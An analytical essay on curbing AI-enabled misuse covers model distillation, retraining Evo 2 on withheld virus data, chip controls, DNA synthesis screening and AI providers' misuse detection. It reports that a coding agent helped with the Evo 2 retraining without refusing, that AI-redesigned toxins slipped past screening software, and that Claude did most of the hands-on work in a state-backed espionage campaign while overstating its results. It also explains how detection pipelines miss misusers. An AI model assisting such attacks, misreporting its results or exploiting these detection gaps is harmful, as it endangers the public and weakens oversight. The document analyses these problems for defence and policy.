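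PC Gamer reports that the Chinese embassy called the White House's earlier accusation pure slander. EconoTimes makes a more useful objection, that the disclosures do not measure how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole. A count of exchanges shows how much a company copied, but not how good its model would have been without the copying. Finding that out would require training the same model with and without the copied answers.

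Other evidence does not settle whether companies that release open-weight models copied their rivals or worked independently. Z.ai credits GLM-5.3's progress to its own further training on hacking tasks, but such training can include answers from a rival's model. Open-weight models trail hosted ones by several months, which fits both explanations, since a company that copies has to wait for the original and one that works independently may be behind. American developers and officials who want restrictions have reason to emphasise copying, and the accused companies have reason to deny it.

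Source gating is more useful if Chinese companies are mostly catching up by copying, because stricter checks on customers could then lengthen the lag and give defenders more time. If they are mostly catching up through their own research, the checks would burden honest customers and gain little. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubts that the American plan will worry Chinese laboratories much in any case.

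### Adding back what a developer left out

Sometimes a model's weights are public but part of the knowledge is missing. The best-studied example is Evo 2, a DNA model whose makers left human viruses out of its training data. Experts had already fine-tuned it on those viruses. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, published by the research organisation GovAI in April 2026, reports a test of whether someone without a background in biology could do the same. Kamile Lukosiute, an AI engineer, did it in one weekend for about $760 using the coding agent Claude Code.

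The recovery was partial. The altered model became clearly better at predicting the viruses it had trained on. It also seemed to improve on similar viruses it had not seen, but by less, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). Claude Code did not refuse any part of the work.

Black, a specialist, had needed several weeks to do something similar. Lukosiute already knew how to train models and could use code that other researchers had published since then, so the comparison overstates what an ordinary person could do with an agent's help. It still suggests that safeguards that rely on fine-tuning being difficult will weaken as coding agents improve.

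Righetti and colleagues judge the danger from this model to be low because other public models do better at the same tasks. The earlier expert work supports this judgment. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, the altered Evo 2 scored 0.6 at identifying variants of the Covid virus that evade immunity, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* also calls Evo 2's abilities too modest and unreliable for someone to make a weapon easily with them, but adds that the filtering was incomplete from the start, since researchers who examined the model's internal activity found some of the unwanted knowledge without retraining the model.

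Filtering has worked better for language models. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes several models with 6.9 billion weights each, whose makers removed text about biological threats from the training data. The models resisted further training on as many as 300 million tokens of such text and kept their other abilities. They could still use dangerous information supplied with the question, so filtering does not help against a person who already has the right documents.

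The tests of Evo 2 mostly measured how well it predicts a sequence, and it had already learned from a vast number of related sequences. The tests of the language models instead measured knowledge that they would have to learn from text. A developer therefore can't assume that filtering will work for a biological model just because it worked for a chatbot.

### Scarce data in biology

Biological models also need less computing than general ones. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth as much computing as GPT-3. Three graduate students at MIT took four months to build Boltz-1, an open model as accurate as AlphaFold 3. The need for chips therefore does little to limit who can build such models.

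Data may limit rebuilding more than computing does. Righetti and colleagues estimate that training AlphaFold 2 cost about $1 million at 2021 prices and might cost as little as $50,000 today. The public database of protein structures it learned from took decades of laboratory work and about $12 billion to build. If a dangerous capability requires measurements that nobody has made yet, cheap computing and capable coding agents will not supply them. Righetti and colleagues are unsure how often that will be true.

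Some researchers recommend controlling access to new datasets on dangerous viruses, for example by checking who wants them and why. One of these researchers, Pannu, says in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that legitimate researchers should have access but that nobody should post the data where people can download it anonymously. Pannu also says that experts have not yet agreed on which data is dangerous, so each developer has to guess.

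Before release, a dangerous dataset resembles fissile material because it takes years of physical work to make, few laboratories can make it, and its owners know where it is. Once released, it can be copied like any other file, so controls can protect future measurements but not the sequences already in public databases.

Developers of the most capable biological models could also keep the weights private and verify their users, which would prevent outsiders from freely retraining the models. More than 100 researchers have endorsed safety tests before release, but developers have run them for fewer than 2.5% of biological models. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* concludes that safeguards on these models must be one layer among several, partly because users can already undo them after release.

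### The fixed work of enrichment

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, and weapons typically use uranium enriched to about 90%. Separative work units measure the effort needed to raise the concentration. The number of units depends on the quantities and concentrations of the material going in and coming out, not on the machine used. Producing 25 kilograms of 90% enriched uranium, which inspectors treat as enough for a bomb, takes about 5,000 units and more than five tonnes of natural uranium.

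Gas centrifuges have made each unit of enrichment work much cheaper. They use roughly a fiftieth of the electricity that the older diffusion plants did, and a centrifuge plant is smaller and easier to hide. This has made it harder to stop determined states from enriching uranium. But a centrifuge plant still has to do about 5,000 units of work for every bomb.

Better training methods reduce the computation needed to reach a given capability. If uranium enrichment had improved at the rate Ho and colleagues estimate for AI, the 5,000 units of enrichment work would have fallen to about 830 after one year, 140 after two and 23 after three. A country would soon have needed only a few machines to enrich enough uranium for a bomb.

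Distillation has no nuclear equivalent. A plant cannot reduce its own work by studying a sample of someone else's bomb-grade uranium.

Retraining an open-weight model is comparable to further enriching uranium that is already partly enriched. Most of the work of enrichment goes into the early stages, so uranium at 20% has already had about nine-tenths of the work needed to reach weapons grade. Inspectors therefore watch it much more closely than ordinary reactor fuel. An open-weight model also comes with most of the work done, and the last step may take only a weekend, as it did for Lukosiute. But a stock of 20% uranium is finite and stays in known places, while anyone can download the model.

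### Whether chips are the new centrifuges

Chip export controls are AI's closest equivalent to controls on enrichment equipment. Chips, like centrifuges, are production equipment that can be reused. But the controls affect each way of rebuilding a capability differently.

| Method | What the developer needs | What chip controls can do |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Many chips, data and skilled staff | Limit who can do it, for a time |
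| Distillation | A base model, fewer chips, and access to a rival's hosted model | Limit the size of the new model, but not the questions |
| Adding back withheld knowledge | An open-weight model, data, and a small amount of rented computing | Almost nothing |

Even for new training, the number of chips needed to reach a given capability keeps falling. Suppose a model takes 10²⁶ operations to train, and a developer has 100 days and chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second but are busy only 40% of the time. The developer needs about 29,000 chips. If better methods cut the operations needed sixfold each year, the same capability takes about 4,800 chips after one year, 800 after two and 130 after three. In less than two years, inspectors who watched only data centres with more than 1,000 chips would miss the training run. Faster chips would shorten that time, and *Mechanisms to Verify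 International Agreements About AI Development* puts the gain in computing per dollar at about 1.3-fold a year. It concludes that an inspection regime has to cover more and more computing over time, or cover a great deal from the start.

Inspectors of enrichment plants have less of this problem because the capacity a country needs to make one bomb's worth of uranium a year has not changed. Inspectors can keep using the same threshold, although the machines have become easier to hide.

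Chip controls can still delay the spread of new abilities. Training the best models probably takes tens of thousands of chips, so a country that cannot buy them will be slower to train its own. The performance effect also helps, because companies with more chips gain from every improvement in method and may stay ahead. The delay is useful in competition between states, and it gives defenders time, if they use it. Chip controls do much less to keep a two-year-old ability from a small group.

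An agreement on chips would last longer if better methods spread more slowly. Plan A, the proposal in the forum discussion of Anthropic's figures, would instead make advances in training methods public, on the assumption that inspectors would be watching every group of computers large enough to use them. backslashN worries that unmonitored groups may soon be large enough, or already are. Keeping the methods secret would slow this down, but ideas are much harder to guard than weights.

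## DNA synthesis screening

A group with a capable model still needs a pathogen to carry out a biological attack. Stewart points out in *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* that anyone who wanted natural smallpox today would have to break into one of two highly secure sites, in the United States and Russia. These stores are biology's closest equivalent to a plutonium vault. But the virus's genetic sequence is public, and companies make DNA to order, so guarding the stores no longer guarantees control of the virus. Governments also need these companies to check who is ordering what.

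### Checking the order and the customer

A scientist who needs a piece of DNA sends its sequence, written as a string of letters, to a synthesis company and gets the DNA by post. Companies that screen orders check both the sequence and the customer before making the DNA.

Software compares an ordered DNA sequence with databases of "sequences of concern", stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. According to *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology*, the software also compares the protein that the DNA encodes, because different DNA sequences can encode the same protein. Under the usual rule, described in *Beyond sequence similarity*, the software flags an order if the closest match in a large database is a known sequence of concern, and otherwise clears it.

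The customer check covers whether the institution is legitimate, whether the person is who they claim to be, and whether the stated research makes sense. Staff look at publications, affiliations and sanctions lists.

When an order is flagged, an employee reviews whether the matching sequence is a real hazard and whether the customer has a good reason to want it. Many flagged orders are harmless, since a dangerous organism also has plenty of ordinary genes, and a vaccine laboratory may need a hazardous sequence for its work. The company may ask the customer for more information, ship the order, or refuse it and tell the authorities.

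False alarms will usually far outnumber real ones. The US standards agency, NIST, sent the makers of several screening programs a set of sequences without saying which were dangerous. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* reports that every program caught more than 95% of the sequences of concern and classified more than 97% of all sequences correctly. If a program that good screens 100,000 orders, ten of them dangerous, and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, it will catch nine or ten of the dangerous orders and raise about 2,000 false alarms. Unlike the busy ports that ignored most of their radiation alarms, a DNA company can easily hold an order for a day while someone emails the customer.

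The most detailed case for screening is *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a guide published by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. Staff at Sentinel Bio, which funds screening projects, wrote the guide, so they have a stake in the field. They say checking sequences is cheap because free programs exist, and that checking customers is the main expense. One study put the cost of checking a customer at $14.04 with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI help, which was at least as accurate. A gene-length order typically costs $70 to $210.

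### The same check for every model

Researchers spent several months comparing more than 200 points at which someone could interrupt a biological attack, such as the sale of pipettes or safety cabinets. They found none as promising as synthetic DNA. Nearly every way of engineering a pathogen that could cause a pandemic requires it, whereas restricting a particular laboratory animal, for example, would only push an attacker towards a different pathogen. An order for DNA is also much better evidence of intent than an order for pipettes. Gene-length DNA is hard to make without specialist chemistry and quality control, so only about 200 companies worldwide sell it.

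DNA synthesis screening applies the same check whichever AI model the attacker used, even a stolen or open-weight one. But a better model could help someone design a sequence that the screening software fails to recognise, so the software has to improve as AI does.

DNA synthesis meets two of the premises of the nuclear argument. Few companies sell gene-length DNA, and a customer they all refuse cannot easily make it at home. Microbiologists spent $300,000 building the poliovirus from scratch in 2002, and the DNA would now cost less than $1,000. This drop in price matters less than the falling cost of AI training, because even a cheap order still goes through a company.

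The premise that a stolen amount is finite fails for pathogens because a virus, unlike uranium, multiplies, so a single missed order could be enough to cause an outbreak. In this respect a pathogen is more like a file of weights. It is also far harder to catch after release than stolen uranium is to find, which makes it even more valuable to intervene before anyone has the DNA.

### When the software misses

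Screening can fail because the software doesn't recognise a dangerous order, or because a company screens badly or not at all. The Microsoft-led study *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, Science, 2025) tested the software by using freely available AI tools to redesign harmful proteins and checking whether screening programs still flagged them. It covered roughly 76,000 designs based on 72 proteins, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. The researchers worked only on computers and made none of the proteins.

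The programs flagged nearly all of the original proteins but missed many of the redesigned ones. According to eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*, one program caught only about 23% of the redesigned proteins. The researchers then worked with the software makers on updates, which most makers released. Average detection after the updates was 72%. Comparing that average with the 23% overstates the improvement, because the 23% was a single program's result and some of the others had done better from the start.

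*Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, the researchers' own account, gives a final average of 97%, counting only the redesigned proteins that were more likely, by computer measures, to work like the originals. This figure is more useful for security because a toxin that no longer works is harmless, but its reliability depends on those measures. IFP reports that a few harmless proteins redesigned in a similar way did not reliably keep their function when researchers made them. If the same is true of toxins, an attacker would have had trouble using many of the designs that passed screening.

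A follow-up paper, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026), tested four updated programs on short pieces of redesigned proteins. Two reliably recognised pieces as short as 50 nucleotides, the units that make up DNA, which was better than the US government asked for at the time. The other two improved after upgrades.

These results are encouraging about this kind of failure. Researchers found a weakness, the software's makers fixed it, and every company that installs the new version benefits. The process is much like patching a browser, but with far fewer installations to update. The remaining 3% still matters if an attacker can keep trying, although each flagged order gives the company a reason to look into the customer.

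### Sequences with no known relative

All of those designs began as known proteins, so the software could learn to recognise the resemblance. A dangerous sequence that resembles nothing in the databases would be harder to detect. IFP notes that researchers have already used Evo 2, the DNA model, to design working viruses that infect bacteria, and that some were different enough from any known virus to count as new species. These viruses don't infect people, but they show that a design can work without closely resembling anything in nature.

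The proposed solution is to predict what a sequence would do as well as check what it looks like. According to *ADAPT*, an earlier programme run by the research arm of the US intelligence agencies produced three screening tools and took the first steps towards such prediction. AI models that predict a protein's structure and function should also help. Nobody has yet shown that these predictions are accurate enough to clear or block a wide range of orders, and too many false alarms would make screening expensive.

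A wholly new pathogen is also difficult for the attacker, who would have to test whether it works. For now, a group with little training is more likely to want a pathogen already known to kill people, which existing software can recognise. But the customer check is more useful against a state laboratory or an expert working alone, because it applies even when the sequence is unfamiliar.

### When a company does not look

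Better screening software helps only if companies use it. As a test, researchers at MIT ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed tens of millions of people, from 38 providers, and 36 shipped them.

That count doesn't separate companies that skipped screening from those that screened and missed the hazard, or noticed it and trusted the customer. Companies are also more likely to trust a university researcher than a stranger. IFP says that people in the field hotly debated the methods of a 2025 study of this kind, but that unpublished tests, including one that IFP's authors helped run, also found screening too weak to stop a determined buyer. They add that a company sent a short fragment of the Ebola genome to their shared office without asking any questions.

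Attackers who know which companies don't screen orders can go straight to one, just as well-informed smugglers will choose a border crossing without a detector. Improving the software at other companies will not stop them.

If they don't know, partial coverage does some good. IFP's authors worked with the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande on a model in which an attacker chooses a provider, may be refused, and may try again unless the police intervene or the attacker gives up. A simple version of it shows why coverage matters so much. Let c be the share of companies that screen, e the share of dangerous orders that their screening catches, and r the chance that a refusal ends the attempt for good. If the attacker picks companies at random, then

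p = chance that one order succeeds = 1 − c × e

chance of eventual success = p ÷ [p + r × (1 − p)]

Suppose screening catches 90% of dangerous orders and half of all refusals end the attempt.

| Companies that screen | One order succeeds | Attacker eventually succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 95% |
| 20% | 82% | 90% |
| 50% | 55% | 71% |
| 80% | 28% | 44% |
| 100% | 10% | 18% |

Raising coverage from 10% to 20% lowers the attacker's chance by five percentage points, while raising it from 80% to 100% lowers it by 26 points, more than twice as much for each company added. The paper's fuller model shows the same general pattern. The paper concludes that patchy screening achieves almost nothing, that the benefits grow quickly once coverage passes 50 to 60%, and that 80% is a sensible target.

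A software update also helps more when coverage is higher. At 50% coverage, raising detection from 90% to 97% lowers the attacker's chance of eventual success from 71% to 68%. At full coverage, the same update lowers it from 18% to 6%. The table also depends heavily on r. If no refusal ever led to an arrest or discouraged anyone, an attacker who kept ordering would eventually succeed at every level of coverage shown, so reporting refused orders to the police matters as much as refusing them.

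The paper compares screening to LoJack, a hidden radio tracker for cars. Car theft fell sharply where LoJack was introduced, even though fewer than 2% of cars had it, because thieves could not tell which cars did. This is a good argument for keeping attackers uncertain, and it fits the success of the hidden detectors in Coogan and colleagues' smuggling simulation. However, the comparison is a poor guide to how much coverage is enough. If 2% of cars have trackers, a thief who steals 100 cars has an 87% chance of taking at least one with a tracker, whereas an attacker may need only one successful order.

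### Printing DNA in the laboratory

Benchtop synthesisers could undermine the premise that synthetic DNA comes from few sources. These machines make DNA in the customer's laboratory, so no outside company handles the order. IFP says that few are in use, but that they are on course to spread and to make longer sequences.

The machine can do the screening itself, printing DNA only after an approved program has checked the sequence. But its owner has physical access to it and may try to tamper with it, much as a person who downloads an open-weight model can remove its refusals. Stewart expects tamper-proof screening to be difficult. IFP is more hopeful, because cryptographic methods can allow screening even on a machine that is never connected to the internet, and because building this in now is much easier than refitting thousands of machines later. But IFP says nobody was working on the problem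 full-time in June 2026.

A DNA synthesizer is still easier to control than an AI model, because its manufacturer can check each buyer and a laboratory that wants a second machine has to buy it rather than copy the first.

### American rules follow the money

DNA synthesis screening has been voluntary for most of its history. In 2009 synthesis companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members promise to check the sequences ordered and the customers. A company that joins pays for checks that its competitors can skip, and gets little in return, because the benefit goes to everyone who might have caught a disease made with synthetic DNA.

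In April 2024 the Biden administration told scientists with federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines only from companies that followed its screening framework. The companies declared their own compliance, and nobody had to test them. A year later President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from the US health department.

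The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline in the president's order. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out what it requires. (NTI is the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which Sam Nunn, co-author of the programme to secure Soviet weapons, helped to found.) Scientists with federal funding must buy from certified suppliers. A certified supplier must

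- screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more with a program that NIST has verified,
- verify its customers and report suspicious orders, and
- keep records for at least eight years.

NIST will also run test attacks on the screening programs and suppliers. Benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified program has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding and be barred from federal grants for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

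This deals with much of what was wrong with the 2024 framework, but only for people who take federal research money. A private company or an individual can still buy from a supplier that does no screening. The rule most directly reaches scientists at universities and research institutes, who are probably not the customers who worry governments most. The rule helps mainly if suppliers find it simpler to screen everybody.

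The certification could itself create a problem, because scientists need to know which suppliers are certified, and anyone else who learns this can guess which ones may not screen. For this reason, IFP had warned against public lists of companies that screen. A law that covered every supplier would remove this problem within the United States, because every lawful supplier there would have to screen.

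*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of *Science*'s news coverage, quotes experts who welcomed the policy but listed further gaps. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thinks the 50-nucleotide minimum leaves room for evasion. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the benchtop rule applies only to new machines, and that the policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy back old ones. Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that NIST will have the money to do so much work so quickly.

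### Bills in Congress and the open letter

Two bills would extend screening to the whole American market. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the Senate bill, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S.3741), in 2026. It would require every provider to screen orders and customers, with civil penalties of up to $500,000 for an individual and $750,000 for an organisation. It also provides for a shared system to detect a dangerous order that a customer has split among several companies, which no single company could notice.

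The bill regulates the sale of benchtop machines but not what people print with them afterwards, so it is weaker on this point than the November policy. The House has its own bill, H.R. 10197. NTI wants Congress to merge the two bills and have the Commerce Department write binding rules within a year. Congress had passed neither by mid-November, and NTI was aiming for passage early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027.

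The bills have unusually broad support. On 3 June 2026 scientists, national security experts, former White House officials and heads of the major AI companies published a letter asking Congress to make screening and record-keeping mandatory (reproduced in GEN's *Open Letter*, 2026). IFP, which organised it with the Foundation for American Innovation, lists OpenAI's Sam Altman and the Nobel laureate David Baker among the signers. The signers call the evidence about present danger from AI "genuinely mixed" but argue that the models are improving fast and that screening was worth having anyway. They want companies to record every order so that investigators can trace those that nobody noticed at the time.

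AI companies lose nothing by supporting mandatory screening, because the duty falls on DNA companies and strong screening weakens the case for restricting AI models. Major American synthesis companies have also endorsed legislation, even though they would have to do the screening. They already screen, and a law would impose the same costs on competitors that don't.

### Beyond the United States

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed the EU Biotech Act, which would mostly loosen regulation but would make screening of synthetic DNA mandatory as a security measure. Britain named mandatory screening a priority in 2025, and New Zealand has introduced legislation. As of June 2026, IFP knew of no mandate in force.

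By IFP's count, the United States has 25% of the companies that make gene-length DNA, the EU has 11% and China has 33%. If every company complied, American and European laws would cover 36% of providers, well short of the level at which the benefits start to grow quickly. Adding China would bring the total to 69%. These are shares of companies rather than orders, and some companies elsewhere screen voluntarily, so real coverage could be higher. Still, a plan that leaves out China is unlikely to reach 80%.

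American rules can influence companies abroad. IFP spoke to a German provider that adopted a better screening program because its customers wanted to qualify for US research grants. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that conditions on access to the American market may spread screening more effectively than diplomacy would. These conditions work only on companies that want American customers, so a small provider that sells only locally may ignore them. Wormuth, who heads NTI and signed the June letter, wants screening high on the agenda of any talks between Washington and Beijing about keeping AI away from terrorists. China has its own reasons to agree, since a pandemic would spread there too.

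### How much of the danger screening covers

Screening covers pathogens that someone builds or redesigns with purchased DNA, but not live pathogens that someone already has. IFP considers securing live pathogens about as important as securing synthetic DNA, because altering an existing organism is far easier than building one. Gronvall notes that scientists can modify DNA in many ways without having it made from scratch. Screening also doesn't apply to toxins extracted from plants, to chemical weapons or to governments that make their own DNA.

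If 80% of serious attempts by small groups required purchased DNA, and screening reduced those attempts' chance of success to the 44% in the table, screening would prevent about 45% of all successful attempts. That assumes nobody switches to another method. Some attackers would, so the true figure would be lower. The share of attempts requiring purchased DNA is probably well above 80% for engineered pandemic pathogens, which could do the most harm. No other single measure is likely to reduce that danger as much at a similar price.

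Screening places little burden on honest users. AI-assisted customer checks would add about 2% to the cost of a cheap order. If screening adds that much to an order and removes 56% of the harm it targets, its targetedness ratio is about 28, counting the added cost as lost value. The June shutdown of Fable 5 had a ratio of about 0.1 by a similarly rough calculation. An analysis that IFP cites estimates that mandatory screening in Britain would return £3.50 for every £1 spent, though any such estimate depends on a guess about how likely a man-made pandemic is.

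IFP describes screening as a way to buy time until vaccines, protective equipment and other defences are good enough to make a pandemic unlikely. Gronvall also wants more money for vaccines and hospitals, which help against natural outbreaks too. Screening is therefore partly a delaying measure, like the restrictions on access to models.

### No equivalent for cyberattacks

Wormuth calls DNA synthesis the point "where digital ideas become physical reality". A cyberattack has no such point, because a working exploit written by a model is already a finished weapon, and the attacker can send it over the same connection that delivered it.

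A hacker needs a computer, an internet connection and perhaps a rented server. Like the pipettes in IFP's comparison, these have ordinary uses, and millions of people buy them, so a seller can't tell from the purchase what the buyer intends. Very few people, by contrast, have a good reason to order part of the smallpox virus. Companies that rent out servers could look more closely at what their customers run, but an exploit written by a criminal can be identical to one written by a security team testing its own software.

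The closest thing to sequence screening is antivirus software, which compares programs with a database of known malicious code. But it runs on the victims' computers, so millions of people and organisations have to install and update it. There is no group of 200 companies through which every attack must pass. Some kinds of attack do have a chokepoint. A ransomware gang, for instance, has to collect its money, and governments can put pressure on the exchanges that handle the payments. But that pressure doesn't stop attackers who aren't seeking money, such as someone who only wants to shut down a waterworks.

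Software instead has a bottleneck on the defenders' side, because one company's patch can protect everyone who installs it. If the attacker uses a hosted AI model, the company running it may be better placed than anyone except the victim to notice an attack in preparation.

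## Misuse detection by AI providers

Someone who prepares an attack with a hosted model sends every request through the provider's servers, often before a victim could notice anything. Social media companies usually see a propaganda campaign only once its posts are circulating. An AI company may see people planning the campaign and writing the posts, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). To use this advantage, the provider has to find a few dangerous users among a very large number of harmless ones.

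### From a flagged request to a ban

Providers first screen requests with classifiers, which on the most capable models can block a clearly forbidden request, such as one for ransomware, before the model answers. But many requests could be harmless or dangerous depending on what the user does next, so providers also look at how an account is used over time. OpenAI says in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that it focuses on patterns of behaviour rather than single exchanges.

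Investigators then look for other accounts and websites run by the same people, for instance by checking for shared internet addresses or web hosting. This is how Anthropic traced about 70 fake local news sites to one account at a French advertising agency. Staff review what the accounts have been doing and decide whether to ban them. They may also warn the victims, the authorities, and other AI companies whose models the same people are using.

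An investigation can start with a blocked request or a tip. In May 2026 one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application for work to alter the chikungunya virus, and investigators traced it to a platform that served dozens of life scientists. In another case All Eyes on Wagner, a project that tracks Russian influence in Africa, alerted Anthropic to an account that Anthropic's own systems had apparently missed. The account wrote pro-Russian items for a radio station in the Central African Republic.

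*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. About 69% had used Claude to develop tools such as malware, while only 6.5% had used it to move through a network after breaking in. Anthropic therefore mostly saw hackers preparing for attacks, which is the best time to stop them.

Providers can ban accounts quickly, but banned users come back. The operator of the life sciences platform regained access to Claude within days. In October 2024 OpenAI exposed a Russian propaganda operation it called "Stop News". A year later, according to OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025), the company banned accounts working for the same operation, whose operators were by then also making videos with other companies' AI tools.

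### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group it believes to be sponsored by the Chinese state using Claude to break into computer networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting a network to attacking it. Claude did 80–90% of the hands-on work. In one typical sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and writing and testing an exploit. A person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving its use.

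Any one of these requests could have come from a company testing its own security. Anthropic says it eventually detected the sustained activity. It then investigated for ten days, banned accounts as it identified them, and warned the authorities and affected organisations. It also improved its classifiers and began work on systems to detect such attacks earlier.

Anthropic reported that a handful of the intrusions had succeeded. The bans may have saved some of the other targets, but the attackers might have failed against many of them anyway. Claude often overstated its findings, for example by reporting passwords that did not work, so people had to check its results. The group also seems to have given other teams access to some victims' networks. Banning the Claude accounts could not remove those intruders. The victims had to do that themselves, so the warnings were at least as important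 as the bans.

### Fake researchers and fake journalists

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed a Russian and an Iranian influence operation in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. Both used ChatGPT alongside older propaganda methods.

Russian operators ran the Social Research Center, which posed as a research platform on relations between India and Latin America. Employees in Latin America, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians, wrote much of what it published. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the operation's main aim was to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region. The operators used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of their false claims spread widely enough to prompt official denials.

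The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. Darren Linvill, a researcher at Clemson University, says in NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) that this shortcut "helped get them caught". In one report the operators said they had impersonated an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis. A Peruvian outlet confirmed that one event took place. After a Polish news report about it, a Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's supporters from entering the country. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) says OpenAI rated the operation five on a six-category scale of how far such campaigns spread, higher than any it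 had disrupted before.

Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and pitches to editors. Between July 2025 and October 2026, about a dozen outlets published nearly 100 of these articles, mostly on the conflict between the United States and Iran. One outlet had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The operators also generated social media comments, which attracted little attention.

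OpenAI could close the accounts but not withdraw the articles. The Middle East Monitor, which had published at least 21 of them, took down the fake authors' pages, but posts on the American site Daily Kos were still up when NPR reported the story. The Russians could also continue much of their work without ChatGPT, because they still had the front organisation and its staff. Publicity probably hurt both operations more than the bans did, since editors and employees now knew who they had been dealing with. It is less clear how much harm there was to prevent, and DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, treats it as an open question whether AI-assisted campaigns like these change public opinion at all.

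### Misuse that nobody counts

Providers' reports cover only the misuse they found, and nobody knows what share of the total that is. Suppose a provider finds 832 misusers in a year. It would have missed about 200 others if it catches 80% of misusers, but more than 9,500 if it catches 8%. Anthropic's actual figure of 832 is also not a full count of its bans, because Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail to classify.

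Trends are also hard to interpret. Guru and colleagues rated 33% of the accounts as medium risk or higher in the first half of the year they studied, and 56% in the second half. They think attackers are becoming more dangerous, but acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise. In its September report, Anthropic says it found no malicious hacking with its Fable or Mythos models. The models' stronger safeguards may be the reason, but Fable had been public only since June, and the report covered activity only until August.

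Each company sees only its own part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that people who misuse AI rarely use only one platform and sometimes use several AI models. Companies also choose which cases to publish, and they get better publicity from cases they stopped than from those they missed.

A provider could estimate how much misuse it misses by comparing its bans with misuse that outsiders find independently. If outsiders reported 20 accounts and the provider had already banned five of them, it would probably be catching about a quarter of the misuse. The estimate would be rough, since outsiders can spot some kinds of misuse more easily than others.

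### A thousand misusers among a billion users

Even an excellent detector raises mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. Let p be the share of users who are misusers, s the share of misusers the detector catches, and f the share of innocent users it wrongly flags. Then

share of alarms that are real = (p × s) ÷ [(p × s) + (1 − p) × f]

Suppose 1,000 of a provider's billion users are misusers. A detector that catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would raise 990 true alarms and about a million false ones, so only about one alarm in 1,000 would be real. Spending half an hour on each alarm would take staff about 500,000 hours, or a year's work for about 250 people.

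Further checks reduce the number of flagged accounts. Suppose a second system reviews each flagged account's whole history, and a third then looks for links to known operations. Each clears 99% of the innocent users still flagged, but the second also wrongly clears 5% of the misusers it checks, and the third wrongly clears 10%.

| After this check | Misusers still flagged | Innocent users still flagged | Share of flagged users who are misusers |
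|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 990 | About 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| Account history | About 940 | About 10,000 | 9% |
| Links to known operations | About 846 | About 100 | 89% |

Staff could review the remaining accounts in less than 500 hours, but the provider would miss 154 misusers instead of 10. Real checks would also work less well together than these, because they all tend to flag the same innocent people. A professional security tester, for example, has a history full of attacks and may use the same tools as known criminals.

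The number of false alarms a provider can accept depends on how it responds to flagged requests. When Fable 5's filters wrongly flag a request, a weaker model answers it, so the user loses little. A wrongful ban is much worse, and a wrongful report to the police is worse still. It therefore makes sense to act on weak evidence when the response is mild, and to reserve bans and police reports for cases a person has examined.

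### Reading people's conversations

A classifier can check a message without anyone reading or storing it. Later checks require the provider to keep records of messages and sometimes to let staff read them. Many users tell a chatbot about their health, their clients or their employer's plans. Some business customers arrange for the provider to keep no record of their conversations, which protects that information but leaves investigators with nothing to review.

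Anthropic's investigations show how much such records can reveal. Anthropic says the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude. Its investigators found internal documents from a Chinese technology company and working passwords for a Russian government database, sent by people who thought they were using a different model.

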